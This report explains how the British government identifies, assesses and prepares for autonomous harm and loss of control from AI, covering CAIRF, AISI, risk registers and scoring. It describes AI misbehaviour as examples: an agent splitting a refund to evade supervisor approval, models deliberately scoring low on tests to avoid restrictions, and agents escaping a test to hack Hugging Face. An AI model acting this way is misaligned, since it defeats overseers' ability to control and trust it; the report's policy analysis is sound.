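# How governments monitor the risk of autonomous harm from AI systems

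## What is autonomous harm from AI, and what does it mean to monitor it?

Autonomous harm from AI is harm caused by actions that an AI system took on its own and that no person ordered or intended. For example, a program might break into another company's computers while carrying out an ordinary task for its owner. Some governments now employ people to watch for such harm. In Britain, the Central AI Risk Function and the AI Security Institute (AISI) do most of this work. The Central AI Risk Function, set up in autumn 2023, keeps the government's register of AI risks. AISI is a government research body that tests AI models.

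Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced this concern in the early days of computer science. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some experts consider a serious loss of control over AI implausible, and some consider it likely. Others give it a modest likelihood but think it is severe enough to deserve attention.

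### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As a chatbot, it answers questions. It becomes an AI agent when someone gives it a task and software tools, and it then chooses and carries out many steps itself, such as browsing the web, writing and running code, and passing pieces of the work to other agents. The *International AI Safety Report* defines an agent as doing this "with little to no human oversight". The lack of oversight matters most for harm because an agent's bad action can take effect at once, without first passing through a person as a chatbot's bad answer usually must.

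Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise in training even if nobody means harm. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which people short of time rated summaries written by an AI system, and the system learned from their ratings. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations that the raters took for real ones. Researchers call this goal misspecification, meaning that the training signal was a poor proxy for the real aim. In another experiment, a system earned rewards for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, so the system learned to go to that place and kept doing so after the researchers moved the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Words such as "deception", which are common in this field, describe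 a system's outputs and their effects, and don't imply that the system is conscious.

Autonomous harm differs from deliberate misuse and ordinary malfunction. In deliberate misuse, a person intends the harm and uses the AI system to cause it. In an ordinary malfunction, nobody intends the harm, which happens because the system does its job badly, as when a hiring tool makes biased decisions. An agent that causes autonomous harm may be very competently doing something nobody asked for. The interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2024, drew roughly these distinctions between malicious use, malfunction and loss of control.

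The line between autonomous harm and malfunction is blurred. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats misalignment and "pure malfunctions" as alternative triggers for the same disaster. It argues that even if researchers solved misalignment, a highly capable system with broad powers could still go wrong through a fault. If that is right, a monitor cannot leave every malfunction to product-safety regulators, and must watch for faults in systems that can act widely before anyone steps in.

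### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Loss of control is a scenario in which one or more general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Loss of control can happen in two ways.

Loss of control is active when the system itself undermines control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or by making itself hard to shut down. In a small, everyday case, a shop might ask an AI agent to clear a backlog of refunds by Friday and require a supervisor to approve any payment above £100. Nobody tells the agent to get round this check, but it splits a £300 refund into three payments of £100, so the supervisor never sees it.

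Loss of control is passive when people stop exercising control. The system's decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque for anyone to follow, or people may trust the system so much that they stop checking it. Competition also discourages checking, since a firm that checks everything is slower than its rivals. For example, staff at a lending office who once read every application might now click "accept" on whatever the software recommends. After some years, no one there could explain a refusal or do the work by hand.

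There is some evidence for the beginnings of the passive kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. It also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours unaided had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. These findings concern attention and skill in narrow tasks, and they are far from showing that a society could become unable to take back a decision. Still, that larger scenario would require effects of this type.

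Research has focused on active, unintended loss of control, and the passive kind has received little study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both, along with a variant in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Active loss of control can also be intentional, because a person could instruct a capable system to resist all later interference. This starts as misuse and becomes loss of control once the system stops responding to the person who launched it.

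### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Active loss of control requires three conditions at once. The system must be able to undermine control (capability), it must tend to use that ability in harmful ways (propensity), and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access and weak safeguards it would need (opportunity). The 2025 review built its account on capability and its use, and treated deployment as background. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* made the deployment environment a separate condition and divided it into the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, the channels through which it can act, and the permissions it holds. For example, an agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities to undermine control that a customer-service chatbot lacks, even if the same model runs both.

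Since the harm requires capability, tendency and opportunity, evidence about only one of them reveals little about the risk. A model may be capable of sabotage but never attempt it, and one with a strong tendency to cut corners may run in a sealed test environment where it can do no damage. Opportunity can also change suddenly without any change to the model, such as when a company connects an existing agent to its payment system.

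*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audited 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment allowed the out-of-scope action to take effect. In 13, the agent carried on when it could have stopped, and six involved tasks that no agent could have completed within its limits. A monitor that studied only the models would have missed the environment's role. The figure of 20 probably overstates that role, because an attempt that a safeguard blocks is less likely to become a published incident. The evaluations were no better a guide, because none of the 102 reported everything needed to estimate how an attempt turns into an effect.

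The conditions are also hard to measure separately. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability but tends not to show it. Tests of propensity can err in the other direction. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) point out in *Scheming in the wild* that behaviour seen in a staged test may never occur in real use, so they looked for real-world cases instead. Because capability and propensity are poorly understood, Stix and colleagues focused on opportunity, since a government or a company can limit an agent's access and permissions today without first working out what goes on inside the model.

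### Three test cases

A criminal who uses a chatbot to write malware is committing misuse, not autonomous harm, because a person chose the harm. AI systems can generate harmful code, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs. Police and cybersecurity agencies will hold most of the evidence of this misuse. But if the criminal launches an agent that goes on to attack targets the criminal never had in mind, that further damage is autonomous harm, even if the criminal is to blame for launching the agent.

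**An agent breaks into a third party's computers to finish a task.** Any damage is autonomous harm because no one told the agent to break in, even though someone gave it the task. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the minister for AI, concerns a real case in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Whether such an event is also a loss of control depends on the definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the term whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, which includes a break-in that surprises them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible,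 so a break-in does not count if the operators can stop the agents and repair the damage.

**Staff no longer understand an automated process well enough to stop it.** This is passive loss of control on a local scale. The process need not be misaligned, and may be doing exactly what its designers specified years earlier. Even if it has an off switch, staff may not dare to use it because the work would stop too. Autonomous harm occurs only when the process does damage, perhaps by cutting off payments to people entitled to them. Until then there is no incident to report or date to record, so monitors who wait for incidents will find the loss of control late.

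### What monitoring involves

Identifying a risk means noticing that it exists and describing how it could lead to harm. Assessing it means judging how likely and how severe the harm is, how soon it could come, and how good the evidence is. Preparing for it means deciding beforehand who will do what and making sure they have the resources to do it. A government can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, it may describe a danger accurately but have no one to contact when it arises.

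This work includes three activities that are easy to confuse. One is horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of risks and changes that are not yet established, which has no fixed list of things to measure. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's Security Service, MI5, described something like it in October 2025 when he spoke of the need to "scope out the next frontier" of risks from autonomous AI systems that may evade human control, according to a House of Lords Library briefing.

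Monitoring a known indicator starts only after somebody has decided what to measure and why a change would matter. For example, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that one of AISI's research priorities is to track the development of capabilities that could help AI systems evade human control. Forecasting means making a claim about the future, ideally with a date and a probability, so that others can check it afterwards.

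Monitoring includes recording the length of task that agents can complete on their own with each new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extending that curve to 2028 is forecasting. Neither activity would have revealed that agents in a test might begin to communicate through an unapproved message board, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in. Horizon scanning looks for such possibilities before they happen, but because it is broad, it also produces many false leads.

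### A risk without an official definition

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked DSIT how it defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. In a reply on 5 March, the minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave no definition and did not address the second question. Narayan wrote that many experts take the possibility of loss of control seriously, described AISI's research, and mentioned up to £27 million for research projects on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Eight days earlier the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had told Parliament that the government's AI Risk Register includes loss-of-control scenarios. Officials may well have a working definition for the register that Narayan's reply left out.

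Many definitions have been proposed. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, offered one and recommended that governments agree on a clear, shared definition with criteria for detection. The British government commissioned the study, according to the House of Lords Library.

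The gap affects how incidents are counted. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, had listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. The News International reported that the Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs, logged more than 300 cases in July 2026 alone. Hardly any of these, and perhaps none, would count under the narrow definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The British government is funding a count of "loss of control" incidents, but its ministers have not told Parliament what the term covers.

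*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a narrow definition because catastrophic cases call for a different urgency and a different response. But a narrow count stays at zero until it is too late to be useful as a warning. A broad count gives earlier signals but also many trivial ones, and Stix and colleagues warn that officials who hear "loss of control" too often will stop listening. They propose grading events by severity and by how hard they are to stop, from a "deviation" through a "bounded" loss of control to a "strict" one that ends in human extinction. Grading would let a government record the refund agent and the Hugging Face break-in on one scale without calling either a catastrophe.

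Warning systems depend on the same choice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, which rise as incidents in real use go from isolated to repeated to widespread, so choosing a level requires a definition of an incident. Measuring trends also requires a stable rule for what to count. The observatory's July figure was almost double June's, but it is based on users' posts on X, so it would also rise if more people used agents or if more of them chose to post about agents misbehaving.

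## Who in the British government watches for AI risks?

Several British bodies share the job. The Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) keeps the list of AI risks, and AISI tests models. MI5 and the other security agencies consider threats to the country. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, plans for national emergencies. Most of this arrangement dates from 2023. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that housed both CAIRF and AISI, and the government has not said publicly where CAIRF went.

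### How the arrangement came about

The government promised to watch for long-term AI risks two years before it set up either body. In its National AI Strategy of 2021, it asked the Office for AI, a policy unit, to coordinate work across departments to "accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". That work would include finding out how much technical expertise the government had. Ministers also accepted that they needed to monitor progress in AI more precisely and in a more timely way.

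In its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the government chose not to write a new AI law. Instead, existing regulators would apply a set of principles, each in its own field. Regulators who each watch one field can miss risks that fall between them, which was a reason to have someone look across all the fields. The white paper included a plan for a central function, and the law firm Burges Salmon identifies CAIRF as the result.

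The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then only a few months old, set up CAIRF in autumn 2023. The exact start date is unclear. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) described the unit on 3 November as recently established, but Bristows' *AI Governance Update* said the government was still setting it up on 16 November. In September 2024 Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, told Parliament that CAIRF brings policymakers and AI experts together to "continuously identify, assess and prepare for risks associated with AI".

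CAIRF remained in place after the change of government in July 2024. That December, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the new ministers would introduce the cross-sector risk register that their predecessors had announced. Lord Vallance, then a minister, replied that CAIRF was responsible for developing and maintaining a register. He added that the government was considering how best to engage the public on AI risks.

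AISI began as a taskforce that the government created in April 2023 to build the first group inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. During the AI Safety Summit that November, ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Markson reported that the institute kept the safety research and testing, while DSIT kept the taskforce's other work, which was to find new uses for AI in public services and to strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. The people who tested models therefore did not also have to promote their use. They had no control over policy, so they had to get their findings to officials who did. The government named CAIRF as one of the teams that would receive those findings.

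In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on risks with security implications. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the government's plans for growth through AI depended on mitigating the technology's risks. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, the government instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The government also created a team there to work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing and domestic security, on studying the criminal misuse of AI.

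### Who does what

CAIRF's main product is the AI Risk Register, which covers risks to national security, the economy and society. CAIRF also prepares common risk scenarios and maps their causes, so that other teams can treat the cause of a problem and not just its effects, according to the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). But CAIRF doesn't manage most of the risks itself. The government's response to a parliamentary committee, published as the committee's *1st Special Report* (2025), gave CAIRF the role of working with AISI and helping departments make AI risks less likely and less harmful, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. So the Home Office, for example, would still have to deal with a risk to policing.

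The AI Security Institute (AISI) produces the technical evidence. According to the House of Lords Library, two of its teams work directly on loss of control. The control team designs and tests ways to stop an AI system from undermining human control, such as having people check behaviour that a monitoring program has flagged. The alignment team funds research into making systems pursue what people intend. In an early 2026 job advertisement, AISI described risk models for AI agents as far less developed than those in comparable fields such as cybersecurity.

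The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on defending their computers. In its assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective. It also saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable if defences did not keep up. Both phrases stand for ranges of probability on a scale the NCSC uses for all its judgements. The assessment mostly concerns attacks by people using AI, but a hospital needs many of the same defences against an AI agent acting on its own.

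The Cabinet Office runs national resilience, the work of preparing for emergencies of every kind. It keeps the National Risk Register under review so that its scenarios suit emergency planning, as Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026. The department also works with the owners and operators of critical infrastructure on cyber threats, according to its 8 June answer in Parliament's official record.

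These roles overlap. If an AI agent broke into a power company's computers, the NCSC would help with the defence, AISI might be familiar with the model, MI5 would want to rule out a hostile state, and the Cabinet Office would plan for a blackout. Each could do its part well without anyone looking at the whole problem. CAIRF's register is meant to help with this gap before an incident, but CAIRF's published remit does not include commanding the response.

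### MI5's warning

Sir Ken McCallum raised the possibility that autonomous AI systems could one day escape human control in MI5's annual threat update on 16 October 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, he said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and described himself as, on the whole, a tech optimist. He said AI might never "mean" harm, but it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it. He thought people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking already about what defending the country might require in the years ahead.

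The speech shows that MI5 considers the possibility serious enough to work on, but McCallum spoke only of potential future risks, so it is not evidence that MI5 had found such a system or expected one soon.

Members of Parliament and peers asked what the government was doing about the warning. On 5 November 2025 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, replied that the misuse of AI or loss of control over it "poses serious risks". He said the Home Office was assessing threats and shaping policy with the intelligence agencies, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre for AI. The House of Lords debated the warning in January 2026. The minister who replied said the issue was about responsibility, not panic or science fiction, and that AI systems must work at a scale and speed that people can control, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

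### From a test result to a minister's desk

If AISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it evades a monitoring program more often than the previous version did, several people have to pass the result on before a minister can act on it. Only some of these steps are publicly documented.

The testing is well documented. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tells job applicants that it has access to several frontier models before their release. In June 2026 a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, and that this had helped identify risks in advance.

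The AI Security Institute has a Risk Assessment Team to turn the result into something policymakers can use, according to *AI Risk Analysis Lead*, a job advertisement from the institute that was online in February 2026. The successful applicant would lead up to three analysts. They would answer questions about emerging risks and produce a new quarterly report on the likelihood and impact of those risks. The advertisement is evidence that the report was planned, but not that it now reaches ministers every quarter.

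Next, the finding should reach CAIRF. The government announced in 2023 that the institute would give CAIRF up-to-date information, and confirmed in January 2025 that the two work together. But the register is not public, so outsiders can't check whether a test result has ever changed an entry. If one did, CAIRF would presumably alert the department most affected, and officials there would brief their minister. That would fit CAIRF's remit and normal civil service practice, but no published case shows it happening.

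AISI also has a shorter route, directly to the Prime Minister, and the evidence for it is better. AISI advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the Prime Minister's office. On 30 November 2026, Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A serious finding can therefore reach the top of government quickly. But this route depends on the Prime Minister's attention, and a letter does not by itself make any department responsible for acting on it.

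Few people carry findings along these routes, and they are hard to hire. The team leader post required developed vetting, a demanding security clearance, and paid between £58,040 and £64,995. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior risk adviser at AISI, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that long and restrictive clearance procedures can prevent experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. AISI has tried quicker ways to hire specialists, and more than 400 civil servants have taken a course on frontier AI that Wallich developed with a colleague. Even so, Wallich thinks the gap between AI's capabilities and their oversight is widening.

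### What changed in 2026

According to *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026), Burnham's government announced its reorganisation on 21 July 2026, and the changes took effect that day where possible. The reorganisation created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines No. 10 with the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* shows where most of DSIT's work was reassigned.

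| Responsibility | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AISI | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service | DSIT | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Minister for AI | DSIT | Cabinet Office and Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
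| CAIRF | DSIT | Not published |

The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet, the weekly meeting of the most senior ministers. Narayan also leads the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs. Its remit is to transform public services and promote economic growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic, a small unit that answered directly to the Prime Minister.

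AISI therefore now sits close to the Prime Minister, which should help its warnings reach the top of government. It also sits beside a taskforce set up to spread the use of AI, and Narayan has to promote that use as well as answer to Parliament for AI safety. DSIT already combined these two aims, but a warning that would slow the government's own AI projects now goes to the minister in charge of delivering them.

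The AI Cabinet committee has a broader purpose. It is supposed to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Burnham, who will chair it, announced it on 30 November to the committee of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. A Cabinet committee brings ministers from different departments together to make decisions for the whole government. If the AI committee meets regularly and looks at AISI's evidence, it could give ministers a place to decide who will act, which a letter to the Prime Minister does not. In early December, the committee had only a few days' record.

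The Budget also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The last Spending Review had already provided £200 million.

### Where is CAIRF now?

As of early December 2026, the government had not said publicly which department CAIRF is in. Its fact sheet on the reorganisation does not mention the unit. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September, seven weeks after the government announced DSIT's break-up, still places the unit in DSIT and misnames it the "Central AI Risk Toolkit Team". CAIRF most likely moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy, and nobody updated the guidance. That would put it in the same department as AISI and the officials who keep the National Risk Register.

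The Government Digital Service encourages departments to keep a central log of their AI risks and to share it with CAIRF. The team's published name and department are both out of date, which makes it harder for officials to follow this advice.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, had warned of this kind of confusion. Its chief executive, Hannah White, welcomed the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet as "long overdue". But in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, its researcher Heloise Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake. Dunlop wrote that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds and that DSIT had only just recovered from the last one. The AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which hosts the Government Digital Service. Moving AI to the centre of government might not help much either, because the digital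 service struggled to change other departments when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

Dunlop conceded that DSIT had at first lacked influence over the rest of government, but thought Burnham should have given it more backing instead of abolishing it. Since it was already gone, she advised demanding clearer responsibilities, and CAIRF would be an easy place to start. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, published in December 2026, gave Burnham's government further advice on handling the risks of AI.

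### AISI's access depends on developers

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, because no British law obliges a company to hand one over. In January 2025 the government said it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing, to strengthen what SCL describes as its voluntary collaboration with developers. That would make the institute harder for a later government to abolish, but AISI could demand a model only if Parliament also granted it that power.

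Ministers have kept legislation open as an option without committing to a date. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told MPs that she was considering specific areas where the government might need to act, rather than one big bill. The government had not published an AI safety bill by the Lords debate in January 2026. In February a minister said that the government would legislate where necessary, but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive, according to Westminster Brief (2026).

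The break-in at Hugging Face put more pressure on this position. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules there were for reporting such incidents. Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to a different committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help evaluating their models, but he did not announce a power to compel them.

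The early access to Mythos and Fable is the best evidence for the voluntary approach. Developers also benefit from cooperating because AISI may find faults they missed. A company that expects a law might share only what the law will require. But cooperation is least certain when it matters most, such as when a test could delay a valuable release, and developers can withdraw without breaking the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, wants Parliament to require testing of general-purpose systems before release.

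Even compulsory testing before release would miss some faults, because they appear only when people use a model. In March 2026 an MP asked how AISI receives systematic information about incidents with autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. Narayan pointed to AISI's work with leading developers. But a developer that knows its model well may still not hear about a fault in a water company's control room.

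### Nobody keeps a central list of the models departments use

In November 2026 a minister said that the government did not centrally track the AI models its departments use. If AISI found a dangerous fault in a model, officials would have to ask each department whether it had the model and what the model could do there. The fault would be more urgent in an agent that can change payment records than in one that drafts minutes.

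The government has a partial substitute, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which Murray (2026) cited in *Government Departments* when an MP asked in February 2026 about a register of AI systems across government. Departments following the standard publish a description of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals with the public, and the government is making this mandatory in stages. The records help citizens who want to know how a department reached a decision, but they are less useful in an emergency. An agent that helps a department's engineers maintain its computers might neither significantly influence decisions nor deal with the public, and so need no record, although it could have more access than any public chatbot.

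Responsibility for the security of the government's own computers has also moved. In June 2025 Starmer transferred it from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, to join it with the work of the Government Digital Service (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). Just over a year later, Burnham moved that service to the culture department. In November 2026 attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, and he ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. While visiting each department, the reviewers could also ask which AI models it runs and what those models can access.

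## How does a harm without precedent get into a risk register?

The British government compares floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power cuts on a common scale to help officials decide what to prepare for. The full comparison, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified, but the government publishes a version called the National Risk Register. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. Loss of control over AI had no entry of its own in the 2025 edition, and none of the new risks the government highlighted in 2026 concerns it.

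The register can include risks that have no precedent. It covers a nuclear miscalculation between other countries and a pandemic of "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. But officials still have to describe such a risk, score it and find someone to take charge of it.

### From a scenario to a score

A government department or agency owns and assesses each risk. It starts with a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of the risk that is still plausible. For river flooding, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and other essential services for several weeks. Every risk gets such a scenario so that officials don't compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

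Guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) told risk owners to base scenarios on suitable background, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. AI loss of control has no precedent on a national scale, so anyone writing a scenario for it has to rely on tests, small incidents and argument.

Next, the owner estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, or the next two years for malicious risks, because these can change much faster. The owner also scores the harm on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. Officials combine the seven scores into one impact score.

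The table shows the current likelihood bands and examples from the impact scale in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*. Likelihood and impact have separate scores, so a risk can score 2 for one and 5 for the other.

| Score | Likelihood in the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
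| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Autonomous harm fits this scale awkwardly. No person intends it, so officials would presumably treat it as non-malicious and assess it over five years. But a five-year estimate would have to cover several generations of AI models that don't exist yet. The impact scale also stops too early, so a scenario with 2,000 deaths gets the same fatality score as one that ends in human extinction, the outcome that worries some researchers most.

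Experts from industry, charities, universities and local organisations then challenge the assessment, pointing out uncertainties and helping to settle inconsistent impact scores. Officials also give each score a confidence rating, which depends partly on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it. On the register's charts, lines extending from each risk's dot show how uncertain its position is, and for a harm without precedent, the length of those lines matters more than where the dot sits.

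The department that owns a risk usually leads the response to it as well. In a national power cut, the energy department would work with the electricity system operator to restore the supply, while other departments dealt with the effects on hospitals or schools. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government decided to keep this arrangement because departments know their own sectors best. An AI agent could cause harm in almost any sector, so it's less obvious which department should own the risk.

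The UK government often adds risks to its register after events. It added "digital resilience failure" in 2026 after a global IT outage in July 2024, and an entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure after reports of such attacks. But officials raised the impact of losing drinking water to catastrophic after further analysis, without waiting for a disaster. The government has also reassessed risks more often since January 2025, so a new risk need not wait years for a formal review.

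Precedent can also mislead. Past pandemics offer some guide, so officials can give a future pandemic a likelihood of 5–25% and assume that up to half the population could fall ill. But before 2023 the published scenario was an influenza-like illness, and planners went into the coronavirus pandemic having assumed that a plan for influenza would largely suit other diseases that spread through the air.

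### Why AI counts as a chronic risk

The government separates acute risks, which are discrete events needing an emergency response, from chronic risks, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over years. It classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The National Risk Register scores only acute risks, which *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2025), described as likely to occur in the next two to five years. If officials thought a serious loss of control was eight years away, it would fall outside the register, however severe.

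The UK government assesses chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 risks and gives none a likelihood score, because officials judged that probabilities work less well for problems that spread through whole systems and last for years. Instead, they reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect each other. The map connects AI to acute risks such as cyber attacks and attacks with biological weapons.

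The entry on AI covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, fraud and other criminal uses. It also includes a warning that AI could advance faster than safety measures, but does not mention loss of control. A planner who relied on it would not learn that the government considers loss of control a risk. The government plans a new edition before the end of this Parliament.

"Chronic" describes only part of the problem. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The risk is chronic if hospital staff slowly forget how to work without their software, but an agent that shuts down the hospital's network overnight requires an emergency response the same morning.

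In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis pointed to the scenarios in the AI Risk Register but made no commitment about the national one. The next national edition, published that July, still treated AI as a chronic risk.

For the national assessment, officials choose a representative range of risks, rather than listing everything that could go wrong, and plan for the consequences that many of them share. A hospital that loses its computers needs paper records and extra staff whether the cause is a storm, a criminal or an AI agent. At every update, the owners of acute risks must also show how chronic risks, including AI, could make theirs worse.

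This approach works less well if the cause is still active. Unlike a storm, an AI agent might keep acting while engineers try to restore the network. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments usually prepare for. A general plan for IT failure might therefore be too slow, and officials are unlikely to discover this unless they work through an AI scenario.

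### What is known about the AI Risk Register

In February 2024 an MP asked what criteria a risk had to meet to get into the AI Risk Register. Saqib Bhatti, then a DSIT minister, gave no criteria but listed what CAIRF would examine: what models can do, how widely people use them and for what, how developers release them, which actors are involved, and other vulnerabilities. CAIRF would also consider how far existing safeguards reduce the risk and where gaps remain.

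Any of these factors can change the risk while the others stay the same. Letting anyone download a model doesn't change its capabilities, but nobody can recall it afterwards. Wider adoption also matters, because a fault that is a nuisance when one firm uses an agent could be a national emergency when most hospitals use it.

Bhatti's list omits a model's own tendencies, although active loss of control depends on them as much as on capabilities. Officials may count them among the "other vulnerabilities" or may have added them since 2024.

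CAIRF's causal maps trace a harm back through the events and conditions that would produce it. For example, a map might show that giving agents more access than they need can lead to deleted records, wrong payments and leaked files. Limiting that access would reduce all three risks, but officials could miss the shared cause if they read each register entry separately. According to the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, the risk logs that departments share with CAIRF should help officials see where mapping would be most useful.

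The toolkit's likelihood scale for departments' own AI projects gives any chance below 5% a score of 1, whereas the National Risk Register divides the same range into three bands. Project teams also multiply likelihood by impact, so a catastrophic event with a 4% chance scores 5, the same as a negligible event that is almost certain. That may be acceptable for managing a software project, but if departments sent CAIRF only their scores, some of the most serious risks would look minor.

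### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. An official wants to know how likely it is that an AI agent will cause a national health emergency within five years, and divides the scenario into steps:

1. An agent that maintains hospital computers gains access to systems outside its task: 30%.
2. If that happens, the agent disables systems at many hospitals before anyone stops it: 20%.
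3. If that happens too, the hospitals cannot restore their systems for several days: 10%.

The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%, which scores 2 on the national scale. Suppose the official then doubles the second figure to 40% because of a new test. The chance of all three rises to 1.2%, which scores 3. Changing one judgement has moved the risk up a band, and perhaps ahead of other risks that need money.

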